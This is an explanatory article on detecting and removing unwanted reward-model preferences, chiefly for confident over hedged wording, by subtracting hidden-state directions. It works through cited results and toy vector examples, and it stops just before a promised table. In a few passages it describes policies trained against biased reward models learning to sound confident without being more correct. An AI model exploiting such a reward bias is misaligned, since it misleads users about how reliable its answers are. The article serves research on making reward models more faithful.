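# Removing an Unwanted Preference from a Reward Model While Keeping the Task Signal

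## How a reward model comes to prefer confident wording

A reward model gives a prompt and an answer a single score, higher for better answers. Developers use the scores to train language models and to pick the best of several answers, because people cannot grade everything a language model writes. The reward model learns to score from judgments, usually human ones, of which of two answers is better. Along with what the judges meant to reward, it often learns unwanted preferences, such as for answers that are long, agree with the user, or sound confident. A preference is unwanted when the score depends on a feature that should not matter between answers of equal quality.

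Some unwanted preferences appear as a direction in the list of numbers from which the reward model computes its score, and a developer can subtract that direction without retraining the model. The hard part is keeping the task signal, which is the information in those numbers that lets the model rank better answers above worse ones.

### Learning a score from pairs

The training data consist of prompts, each with two answers and a label for the better one. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y^+$ for the answer the judge chose and $y^-$ for the other. To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, set it out, the probability that a judge prefers $y^+$ is

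$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts the difference between two answers' scores into the predicted probability that a judge prefers the first. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Training makes the judges' actual choices as probable as possible under the model by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over the dataset. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding ten points to every answer's score would change no prediction, and a score of 4 is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

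The simplest use of a finished reward model is best-of-N: a language model generates N answers to one prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The other main use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the scores train the language model itself. The language model in either role is the policy, written $\pi$, and RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

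$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common algorithm for maximising this objective.

Both uses magnify small preferences. Suppose confident wording adds half a point to an answer's score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is a mild preference, since a judge with it would pick the confident one of two otherwise equal answers 62% of the time. But best-of-N keeps the higher-scoring answer, so it would pick the confident one every time.

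### Hidden states and directions

A reward model usually starts life as a language model. Such a model passes text through many layers, and each layer produces a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for every token (a word or piece of a word). An ordinary language model has a final step that turns the last vector into a prediction of the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace that step with a linear layer that returns one number. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, whose method of subtracting directions recurs throughout this subject, work with the final-layer vector at the last token of the answer. This vector is the hidden state $h$, and the linear step is the reward head $w$:

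$$r = w \cdot h + b.$$

The dot in $w \cdot h$ means the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The constant $b$ is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect comparisons between answers.

Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the geometry. Suppose $h = (2, 1)$ and the direction is $p = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length one because $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. Their dot product is $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$, which measures how far $h$ extends along $p$. Multiplying $p$ by this number gives the projection of $h$ onto $p$, $(1.2, 1.6)$. Subtracting the projection from $h$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component along $p$ because its dot product with $p$ is zero. Every hidden state splits this way into a part along the direction and a part at right angles to it.

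The score splits too. With $w = (3, -1)$ and $b = 0$, the full score is $3 \times 2 - 1 \times 1 = 5$. The part along $p$ contributes 2 points and the remainder contributes 3. Suppose $p$ represents confident wording, and rephrasing the answer more boldly moves its hidden state one unit along $p$, to $(2.6, 1.8)$. The score rises to 6, because the reward head adds $w \cdot p = 1$ point for each unit of confidence.

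A feature "is a direction" if adding it to a text shifts the hidden state by roughly the same vector whatever the text is about. The linear representation hypothesis, which Fein and colleagues credit to Park and colleagues, is that models encode high-level concepts in this way. It may not hold for a given feature, but Fein and colleagues use it as a first approximation, which is good enough if the main part of a preference lies along one direction. In their experiments, the approximation worked for length, expressed uncertainty and answer position, but much less well for agreement with the user, so it needs to be checked for each feature.

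### From a correlation to a score

Nothing in the training formula separates a reason for a judge's choice from something that merely accompanied it. The mechanism is easy to see in the reward head. Each training step on a pair changes $w$ by an amount proportional to

$$(1 - P)\,(h^+ - h^-),$$

where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the hidden states of the two answers and $P$ is the probability the model already gave to the judge's choice. If judges choose the more confident answer more often than not, the differences $h^+ - h^-$ point on average somewhat along the confidence direction, and training adds a little of that direction to $w$. It goes on doing so until the model's predictions match the frequencies in the data. (Training also changes the layers that produce $h$, which can make the feature easier to pick up, but the pressure is the same.)

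Wang and colleagues built a dataset in which the user proposes the correct answer while admitting doubt. They planted the opening "Yes, you are right." in 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. A reward model with access only to this opening would minimise its loss by adding $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ points for it, because $\sigma(1.39) = 0.8$. A real reward model has access to much more information, so the number of points it adds depends on how well everything else in the hidden state predicts the choice.

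A reward model could come to prefer confident wording in two ways, which differ in what a repair would sacrifice. Judges may like confidence and choose the bolder of two equally good answers. Wang and colleagues represent this case in their causal diagram as a direct arrow from the irrelevant feature to the human label. Or judges may care only about correctness, while confident answers in the data happen to be correct more often. A reward model that cannot fully verify an answer will then use confidence as evidence of correctness. This is a sensible way to predict correctness, but it fails once a policy trains against the score, because the policy can learn to sound confident without becoming more correct.

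Collecting more data of the same kind does not help in either case, because a larger sample only estimates the same correlation more precisely. Wang and colleagues classify such errors as irreducible.

### The evidence for confident answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested finished reward models for this preference in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They used RewardBench, a benchmark of nearly 3,000 prompts, each with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") answer. They added an instruction to each prompt to state confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, and ended each answer with a random confidence score, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. In an example printed in full in the 2024 preprint, the user asks how to detail a car, and a rejected answer about washing, vacuuming and waxing ends with "Confidence: 2". The text above that line is identical in the high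 and low versions, so any difference in the reward model's score comes from the confidence number.

The main comparison covered an ordinary reward model, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, and a language model, Tulu-2-DPO-7B. The latter was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that does not use a separate reward model. Its implicit score for an answer is based on how much DPO training changed the probability it gives that answer.

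| Comparison | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Tulu-2-DPO-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair, no confidence line | chosen 2,737, rejected 231 | chosen 2,240, rejected 745 |
| Same chosen answer, high or low confidence | high 2,884, low 89 | high 1,780, low 1,205 |
| Same rejected answer, high or low confidence | high 2,598, low 374 | high 1,755, low 1,222 |
| Chosen with low confidence, rejected with high | chosen 1,198, rejected 1,754 | chosen 1,922, rejected 1,063 |

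A good answer arguably deserves a high confidence score, so the result for chosen answers is weak evidence of a bias on its own. The rejected answers are better evidence, because ArmoRM scored the high-confidence version above the low-confidence one in 87% of those pairs even though judges had rejected the answer. When the better answer stated low confidence and the worse one stated high confidence, the share of pairs in which ArmoRM ranked the better answer first fell from 92% to 41%. Tulu showed the same tendency, but much more weakly.

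Leng and colleagues ran the test on 15 models, and all of them gave high confidence the higher score more often than low confidence, for both chosen and rejected answers. By their counts, ten of the models scored the confident rejected answer above the less confident chosen one in most pairs.

Much of this preference depends on the added instruction. When Leng and colleagues removed it and kept only the confidence lines, the preference shrank in most models. ArmoRM's margin for high confidence on rejected answers fell to 1,510 against 1,358, and in one model, stablelm-2-12b-chat, the preference reversed. None of the 15 models still ranked the rejected answer first in most of the mismatched pairs. In some models, however, the preference stayed strong without the instruction. Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture still favoured high confidence on rejected answers by 2,539 to 385. The tendency is therefore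 common, but the largest figures come from prompts that explicitly ask for a number, so they don't measure the size of the effect in everyday answers. A number on the last line also differs from a hedge in the prose, though Fein and colleagues found that all five reward models they tested preferred direct wording to hedged wording.

The experiment does not show where the preference comes from. Leng and colleagues did not count how often confident answers are preferred in the data used to train these models. They note that such datasets generally contain neither requests for a confidence score nor answers that state one. If that is right, the models are very unlikely to have learned to prefer "Confidence: 9" from examples of it. More likely, a preference for confident prose carried over to the number. That would fit the idea of a shared confidence direction, but it is an inference, and nobody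 in this literature has shown it for these 15 models.

There is better evidence that the preference reaches the policy. Leng and colleagues first observed that models trained with RLHF or DPO stated confidence mostly near the top of the scale, while the same models before that training gave a wider spread of scores. They then trained a Llama3-8B policy twice with PPO on the same prompts. A quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score. One run used the original reward model, and the other used a version fine-tuned to reward high confidence on chosen answers and penalize it on rejected ones. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.22 with the original reward model and 0.12 with the altered one. Accuracy was about 77% in both runs. Because the runs differed in their reward model, it is hard to attribute all of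 the overconfidence to the policy.

### Two aims that are easy to confuse

Removing confidence from a reward model can mean two things. One is concept erasure, which aims to make the feature unreadable from the hidden state, so that no predictor in a stated class (all linear classifiers, for instance) can tell a confident text from a hedged one. The other is making the score stop depending on the feature, whatever the hidden state still contains. Wang and colleagues define a version of this second aim, called counterfactual invariance. If $T(z)$ is the prompt and answer as they would have been with the feature at value $z$, then counterfactual invariance requires $r(T(z)) = r(T(z'))$ for every pair of values, so changing only how sure the answer sounds does not change its score.

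The small vectors from earlier show that we can stop the score from depending on confidence without removing confidence from the hidden state. If we leave the hidden state at $(2, 1)$ and remove the confidence direction from the reward head, $w = (3, -1)$ becomes $w - (w \cdot p)\,p = (2.4, -1.8)$. The score is now 3, and moving the hidden state any distance along $p$ doesn't change it. Yet $p \cdot h$ is still 2, so the hidden state still encodes how confident the answer sounds.

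The reverse implication holds only on average. If no linear classifier can recover the feature from $h$, a linear reward head cannot either, so confident and hedged texts receive the same average score. But rewriting a particular answer to sound more confident or more hedged may still change its score.

Equal averages may not be desirable. In the causal diagram that Wang and colleagues assume, a counterfactually invariant score must also be statistically independent of the feature, and their training method enforces that independence. But if confident answers are correct more often, a reward model that scored only correctness, and did so perfectly, would still give them a higher average. Forcing the averages to match would then discard some of the model's information about correctness, which is the task signal.

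If a developer's complaint is about the scores, the first aim is usually to make the score independent of confident wording. The developer can test this by rewriting answers to sound more or less confident and comparing their scores. A classifier may still detect hedging in the hidden state afterwards, but that alone doesn't mean the removal failed. Complete independence may be too strong an aim, because the score would then treat a confident error and a hedged one alike.

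## Deciding what should go and measuring it first

Before editing a reward model, a developer needs to write down how it should score confident and hedged answers, precisely enough that a test could show the model failing. General guidance for language models is rarely that precise. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks its assistant to be forthright about its knowledge and confidence and to clarify uncertainty whenever needed. This is a sensible aim for a policy, but it doesn't specify how much a hedge should lower the score of a correct answer, or whether it should raise the score of a wrong one.

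### An ordering of four answers

Fein and colleagues write the target as a ranking of four answers to the same question. $C$ is a correct answer stated directly and $I$ is an incorrect answer stated directly. $C{+}U$ and $I{+}U$ are the same two answers with an expression of uncertainty in front. An unbiased reward model should satisfy

$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I).$$

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" A confident "Canberra" should rank first, followed by a hesitant "Canberra" and then a hesitant "Sydney". A confident "Sydney" should rank last because it is the most likely to mislead.

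Suppose a reward model gives the direct "Canberra" 5 points and the direct "Sydney" 3, and subtracts 4 points for any hedge. The hedged versions then score 1 and −1, both below the direct "Sydney". Both rankings are errors, but placing the hedged "Canberra" below the direct "Sydney" is worse because it puts a wrong answer above a right one. This happens whenever the hedging penalty is larger than the margin $r(C) - r(I)$, so it affects questions with small margins first.

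No fixed bonus or penalty for hedging can repair this. If a hedge changes every score by the same amount $d$, the first inequality requires $d \le 0$ and the last requires $d \ge 0$, so $d = 0$. Hedged and direct versions then tie, which the ordering permits, so a score that ignores confidence satisfies it as long as it still ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. To satisfy the ordering without ties, the reward model has to penalise hedging on correct answers and reward it on incorrect ones.

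### Why confidence is only partly unwanted

A reader who gets a correct answer is better off without a needless hedge, so some preference for direct wording is part of what the reward model ought to learn. The difficulty is that the reward model doesn't know for certain which answers are correct. Let $p$ be the probability, given everything else in the hidden state, that an answer is right. Suppose direct wording is worth $a$ points if the answer is right and costs $b$ points if it is wrong. The expected gain from direct wording is

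$$p\,a - (1-p)\,b,$$

which is positive when $p > b/(a+b)$. If a confident error does three times as much harm as a confident truth does good, the reward model should favour direct wording only when $p$ is above 75%. The ordering fixes the signs of these effects and leaves their sizes to the developer, who might reasonably choose a higher threshold for medical advice than for film trivia.

This also explains why Fein and colleagues limit the ordering to a reward model "with capability on a task". A model that cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones has no basis for rewarding confidence on the right ones.

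So the part of the preference worth keeping rises and falls with the chance that the answer is correct, and the part worth removing applies to right and wrong answers alike. The developer also has to specify whether *confident* means free of hedges or emphatic, as in "I am certain that". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, reports an earlier finding that reward models scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative scores. On that evidence, the main problem in prose is a penalty for hedging, and a test that compared only emphatic and hedged answers could not separate that penalty from a reward for emphasis.

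### Measuring the penalty for a hedge

Fein and colleagues measured this dislike with contrast pairs, which give the same answer to the same question in two wordings: "The answer is …" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …". They used four sets of multiple-choice questions: GSM8K-MC (grade-school maths), MMLU (57 academic subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with the three most plausible wrong answers) and 18 tasks from BigBench. Because these questions have known answers, they could construct all four versions in the ordering and check each comparison.

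They used separate examples for finding the direction and for testing: 500 and 13,542 for MMLU, and 500 and 738 for PlausibleQA. A direction computed from the test examples would partly overfit to those particular questions, making the repair look better than it is. The split protects against this, but it cannot show whether the result holds for other ways of hedging, because both sets use the same phrase.

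The five reward models were one from 2023, built on the DeBERTa language model, and four newer ones with stronger benchmark results. Three of the newer ones are from the Skywork family and one is from AllenAI. Their names include the underlying language model and its size in billions of parameters. The table gives the results before any edit.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points, average of four datasets) | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer, GSM8K-MC | Same comparison, PlausibleQA |
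|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 26.7% | 31.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 1.8% | 6.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 3.3% | 23.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 5.6% | 62.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.7% | 8.3% |

Accuracy here is how often the correct answer outscores the incorrect one. Putting a hedge in front of the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points across the five models. On GSM8K-MC, the hedged correct answer outscored the direct wrong one in only 25% to 47% of cases, depending on the model. The last step of the ordering held even less often. Among the four newer models, a hedged wrong answer outscored a direct wrong one in only 0.7% to 5.6% of GSM8K-MC cases, when it should always have scored at least as high.

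DeBERTa's accuracy with hedged correct answers averages 40.1% over the four datasets. Adding back the 9.4 points it lost puts its accuracy on plain answers at about 50%, no better than chance. It therefore had little accuracy to lose, and its small loss is not a sign of better judgment.

AllenAI-Llama-8B is an exception on PlausibleQA, where it preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time, compared with only 5.6% on GSM8K-MC. A developer who measured the preference on one dataset could therefore badly misjudge it on another.

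The test has a small confound, because the hedge adds seven words as well as doubt. The four newer models penalise longer answers in another of Fein and colleagues' tests, so some of their penalty for the hedge could be due to length. Length can't explain DeBERTa's penalty, because DeBERTa rewards longer answers. A neutral opening of the same length would be an easy control.

### Splitting the results by what the reward model gets right

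An average penalty can't show how much of the preference is worth keeping. To find out, Fein and colleagues split questions by whether a reward model ranked the plain answers correctly, then checked how often it preferred the direct version of the correct answer to the hedged version in each group. If the preference for directness followed the model's ability to recognise the answer, it should be strong on the questions the model ranked correctly and weak or reversed on the others.

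| Reward model | GSM8K-MC: plain ranking right | GSM8K-MC: plain ranking wrong | PlausibleQA: plain ranking right | PlausibleQA: plain ranking wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 78.6% | 61.4% | 71.1% | 55.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 100.0% | 99.4% | 97.5% | 82.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 100.0% | 99.7% | 95.0% | 78.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 99.9% | 99.6% | 84.6% | 23.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 87.2% |

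On PlausibleQA, every model preferred direct wording less often when it got the plain ranking wrong. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version in most of those cases, which is the wanted behaviour. This is the best evidence in the baseline results that the preference for confidence contains some task signal. On the maths questions, the four newer models preferred direct wording almost equally often whether they got the plain ranking right or wrong.

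A difference between the groups could still exist, because these percentages count only which version scored higher, not by how much. For example, a reward model might give direct wording a flat bonus of 5 points, plus 1 point when it recognises the answer and minus 1 when it does not. Direct wording would then win by 6 points in one group and by 4 in the other, but the table would show 100% for both. Without the flat bonus, the model would score direct answers higher in the first group and hedged ones higher in the second. The average score difference is therefore worth recording alongside the win rate, because a win rate near 100% can hide the information that the edit is meant to preserve.

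### The sign can differ between models

On Fein and colleagues' maths test, lowering the scores of long answers would have been the wrong repair for four of the five reward models. A developer might assume it was the right one, because a common complaint about reward models is that they favour long answers.

They wanted length to make no difference to the score when correctness is fixed, though the score could still be related to length elsewhere. To test this, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve each GSM8K problem 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had the same model expand the correct solution, to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model would choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one was short or long.

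| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, verbose correct answer | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa scores 83.7% when the correct answer is far longer than its rival, but a model that always chose the longer text would score close to 100% in that condition. When the lengths are similar, DeBERTa performs at chance. The newer models have the opposite problem, a preference for short answers, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long ones. A per-word penalty would therefore help DeBERTa but make AllenAI-Llama-8B worse.

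Some of the drop in the newer models may be justified. The rewriting prompt asked for two to three times the length with the same final answer, and a reader could reasonably find the padded version worse. The test also had no verbose incorrect answer for comparison. It shows that verbosity can make these models score a wrong answer above a right one, which is a fault under any reasonable target, but it can't show that padding shouldn't affect their scores at all.

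The sign can change within one model. On RewardBench2, a general benchmark for reward models, AllenAI-Llama-8B's scores have a rank correlation of 0.37 with length. That figure pools answers to different prompts and doesn't hold quality fixed, so the longer answers may be better. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same open-ended prompt, the average correlation was slightly negative, at −0.06. The second figure is more relevant to best-of-N, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

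When the prompt listed several options, the models also differed in which position they preferred, with DeBERTa favouring the last option and the four newer models favouring the first. A preference for agreeing with the user is harder to remove, because whether agreement should raise or lower the reward depends on whether the user is right.

### Can preference data show that a feature is spurious?

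So far, the argument has relied on questions with an answer key. Most preference data have none, and there is a serious objection to calling any feature unwanted on the strength of such data alone. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, a later paper by an overlapping group, give a definition that makes the problem precise. They start from a true reward $R$, a list of measurable features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ such as length and confidence, and an audit distribution, meaning the collection of prompts and answers on which the developer takes the measurements. A feature $\phi_i$ is spurious if knowing its value does not change the expected true reward once the prompt $x$ and all the other features are known:

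$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid x, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_K] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid x, (\phi_j)_{j \ne i}].$$

Otherwise the feature is structurally relevant.

The definition depends on the true reward, which nobody observes. Judges' choices constrain it only loosely, because many different reward functions fit the same choices equally well. For instance, judges who like a confident tone can make the same choices as judges who care only about correctness. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that preference data can fail to distinguish a spurious feature from a structurally relevant one, however large the sample.

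Whether a feature is structurally relevant or spurious also depends on which other features are on the list. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that 80% of confident answers to a prompt are correct but only 50% of hedged ones. If confidence is the only feature on the list, it is structurally relevant, because the expected reward is 0.8 for confident answers and 0.5 for hedged ones. If correctness is also on the list, confidence becomes spurious, because it doesn't affect the reward once we know whether the answer is correct.

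Other papers would classify this example differently. *CARMO* (2024) defines a feature as spurious if it is nearly uncorrelated with the reward. With equal numbers of confident and hedged answers, the correlation here is about 0.31, so confidence would probably count as relevant. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) requires a spurious factor to have no causal influence on the true reward. Rewriting an answer in a bolder tone doesn't make it correct, so confidence is spurious by that test. The causal definition suits a repair better, because a policy in training can change its tone much more easily than it can become correct.

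But under the strict ordering of the four answers, a direct correct answer is truly better than a hedged correct one, so tone affects the true reward even with correctness held fixed. This complicates the causal verdict, because confidence is then structurally relevant under Lamparth and colleagues' definition too. Anyone who accepts the strict ordering can't consistently call confidence as a whole spurious, but they can still call part of the hedging penalty unwanted, namely the part that is the same for right and wrong answers.

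Lamparth and colleagues accept much of the objection. They say that dividing features into spurious and relevant simplifies a continuum, and they note that the labels can change with the audit data. Length, for example, may directly improve an answer by making it more complete, but may also reflect hedging or flattery. They also point out that whoever chooses a feature to remove is declaring it spurious, whether or not the data could have established that. In practice, the developer decides on the label and needs evidence from outside the preference data to defend it.

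High accuracy on held-out preference pairs doesn't show that a reward model has learned the intended reward. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes robot-control tasks in which learned rewards predicted preferences well, yet policies trained on them did poorly on the true reward, even with more data. Contrast pairs are more informative because they change the feature directly, but someone has to confirm that nothing else about the answer's quality changed. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) likewise says that when features are classified by what would happen if they were different, a person must at least read through the altered examples. This check takes seconds when the feature is "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a multiple-choice answer. In an open-ended answer about a medical symptom, the hedge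 may be part of the advice, so the reviewer has to decide whether the answer is equally good without it.

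## Finding the direction

After defining and measuring the unwanted preference, the developer finds the direction in the hidden state that corresponds to the feature. Fein and colleagues do this with contrast pairs and a few lines of arithmetic, without training anything.

### From contrast pairs to a direction

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write two texts for each question, one with the feature and one without, and keep everything else the same.
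2. Run both texts through the reward model and record the final-layer hidden state at the last token of each.
3. Average the hidden states of the texts with the feature ($\mu_1$) and, separately, of the texts without it ($\mu_0$).
4. Subtract $\mu_0$ from $\mu_1$.
5. Divide the result by its own length, so that the direction has length one.

In symbols,

$$p = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert}.$$

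Suppose direct answers have an average hidden state of $(2.0, 1.9)$ and their hedged versions average $(0.8, 0.3)$. The difference is $(1.2, 1.6)$, and dividing it by its length, 2, gives $p = (0.6, 0.8)$. Subtracting in the other order would give $(-0.6, -0.8)$, but the edit would be the same, because the projection $(p \cdot h)\,p$ is the same for $p$ and $-p$.

The last token is used because only its vector can reflect the whole answer. In most current language models, each token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal", where the vector for "bar" can't reflect which meaning is intended because the words that show it come later.

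Fein and colleagues call each direction a probe. Their templates, shortened, are:

| Feature | Prompt | Text with the feature | Text without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Question | "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is {answer}." | "The answer is {answer}." |
| Length | Maths problem | Verbose correct solution | Concise correct solution |
| Position | Question with the options in a sentence | Correct answer, listed first in the prompt | Correct answer, listed last in the prompt |
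| Agreement | Question, then "I think the answer is {suggestion}." | "The answer is {suggestion}." | "The answer is {other answer}." |

They used 500 examples for most datasets. For BigBench they used 1,172, with at most 100 from each task, and computed one direction for all the tasks together. For length in open-ended answers, they had a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, write 64 answers to each of 293 prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions. They used the two longest answers to each prompt as texts with the feature and the two shortest as texts without it, for 586 of each.

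A few hundred examples can be enough because they are paired. When every question appears in both groups, the difference between the group averages equals the average difference within pairs, so most of what the two texts in a pair share, such as the topic, cancels. What remains in each pair is the shift due to the feature plus something particular to that question. Suppose the particular part is five times as long as the shift and points in unrelated directions from one question to the next. Averaging over 500 pairs divides its typical length by $\sqrt{500} \approx 22$, which leaves it at about 22% of the length of the shift. Averaging does not remove an unintended difference that recurs in every pair, so a developer with limited time should design the pairs carefully before adding more of them.

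### Why a good predictor can be a bad direction to remove

Another way to find a direction is to train a logistic classifier to tell hedged texts from direct ones and use its weights, but these can be the wrong direction to subtract even when the classifier is excellent. The classifier computes $\sigma(v \cdot h + c)$, the probability that a text has the feature, and its weights $v$ form a vector just like $p$. Fein and colleagues trained such classifiers as a separate check. For hedging, the area under the curve (the chance that the classifier ranks a random hedged text above a random direct one) ranged from 0.81 for DeBERTa to 1.00 for two of the newer models.

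A hidden state with two entries shows why. Let $z$ be 1 for a confident answer and −1 for a hedged one, let $q$ be the answer's quality, which varies independently of $z$, and suppose the model stores them as

$$h = (z + q,\; q).$$

A classifier with weights $(1, -1)$ recovers confidence perfectly, since $(z + q) - q = z$. The second entry contains no information about confidence by itself and gets a weight of −1 only because subtracting it cancels the quality mixed into the first entry. The difference of means gives the second entry no weight, because averaged over answers of all qualities, confident and hedged texts differ by $(2, 0)$. The direction is therefore $(1, 0)$.

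Suppose the reward head is $w = (1, 1)$, which gives a score of $z + 2q$. Nulling the classifier's direction changes the hidden state to $(q + z/2,\; q + z/2)$, but the score is still $z + 2q$ because the reward head is orthogonal to that direction. Nulling $(1, 0)$ instead leaves $(0, q)$ and a score of $q$, which ignores confidence and still ranks answers by quality.

The difference of means estimates how the hidden state moves when the feature changes, while classifier weights describe how best to detect the feature amid other variation. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$. These point the same way as the difference of means if, for instance, the hidden state varies equally in all directions within each group, but there is no reason to expect that in a reward model. When the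 sample is small, the weights also depend on details of the training. The hidden state of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 entries, and 500 pairs supply only 1,000 texts, so many different weight vectors will usually separate the training texts perfectly.

Fein and colleagues justify using the difference of means partly by citing *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares ways of detecting and steering concepts in two Gemma language models. With 144 training examples per concept, the difference of means was among the best methods for detection. This supports their choice less than it seems to, because the example above shows that a good predictor may be useless for removal, and the models tested were not reward models. A better argument is that the difference of means directly estimates the effect of the rewording.

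### Sparse autoencoders and covariance

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a long list of vectors and reconstructs each hidden state as a combination of a few of them. Each item on the list is called a coordinate. The encoder calculates how active each coordinate is, and the decoder holds each coordinate's vector.

Jørgensen and Hansen regard the encoder as a detector and, for the reason just given, don't expect its weights to represent features cleanly. Editing therefore usually uses the decoder vector. The autoencoder needs no labelled examples, so it could reveal preferences that nobody thought to test for. But someone then has to identify which coordinate represents confidence, and the results depend heavily on how well they do it. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either detection or steering. Jørgensen and Hansen instead chose the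 coordinates using labelled data (posts from the Stack Exchange forums and their tags), and found that steering then came close to the performance of LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but not to that of prompting.

A further option is to use the covariance between the hidden state and the feature:

$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[(h - \bar h)(z - \bar z)\big],$$

where the bars denote averages. This suits features that come in degrees, such as the number of words or hedges. For a feature that is only present or absent, it gives nothing new. If a share $s$ of the texts have the feature and $z$ is 1 for those and 0 for the rest, then $C = s(1-s)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, which points in the same direction as the difference of means over the same texts.

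The covariance direction has a direct connection to the score, because

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w \cdot h,\; z) = w \cdot C.$$

Removing the component along $C$ from the reward head stops the score from covarying with the feature in the data used to calculate $C$. This is close to what the developer wants if the data consist of contrast pairs. But if $C$ is calculated from ordinary answers, it also contains whatever tends to accompany the feature. For example, if confident answers in the data are more often correct, $C$ contains some of the direction for correctness, and the edit removes some task signal along with the bias.

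### Tying coordinates to attributes

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) combines an autoencoder with covariance directions. The method assigns one coordinate in advance to each of seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The network is small for an autoencoder, with 256 coordinates for a hidden state of 4,096 entries, and it keeps the half with the largest activations. It trains on the differences between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected answers in 53,678 ordinary preference pairs.

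Liu and colleagues first use natural differences in the text to make the confidence coordinate represent confidence. A fixed rule measures each attribute, such as a word count for length. Training pushes the attribute's coordinate to correlate with the measured difference more strongly than any other coordinate does, and penalises the other named coordinates for tracking the same measurement.

Natural differences between answers aren't enough to separate confidence from the traits that usually accompany it, so for most attributes the training data also include controlled rewrites. A rewrite that makes an answer more confident should raise the confidence coordinate and change it more than competing coordinates, while one that makes the answer less confident should lower the coordinate.

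Rewriting can change text in ways unrelated to the instruction. An additional coordinate therefore captures the changes common to all the rewrites, and the later edit does not use it. The hedging coordinate is based only on natural differences, not rewrites, so it is the most likely to pick up other features that correlate with hedging in the data.

Liu and colleagues use the trained coordinates to detect attributes. They run individual answers through the encoder and calculate the covariance between the hidden state and each coordinate's activation. This covariance gives the direction they remove from the reward head, which they use instead of the coordinate's decoder vector. They choose the strength of the removal separately for each attribute.

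The table shows what each part contributes, averaged over five reward models. Correlation is between a coordinate and the measured attribute. Sign accuracy is how often a rewrite moves the coordinate in the right direction. The last three columns give the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, when the method corrects one attribute, which it picks for each dataset. In RM-Bench-Hard, the better answer has the plainer style. Arena-StyleConflict contains 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and the other was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. JudgeBiasBench covers seven superficial qualities, including length and assertiveness.

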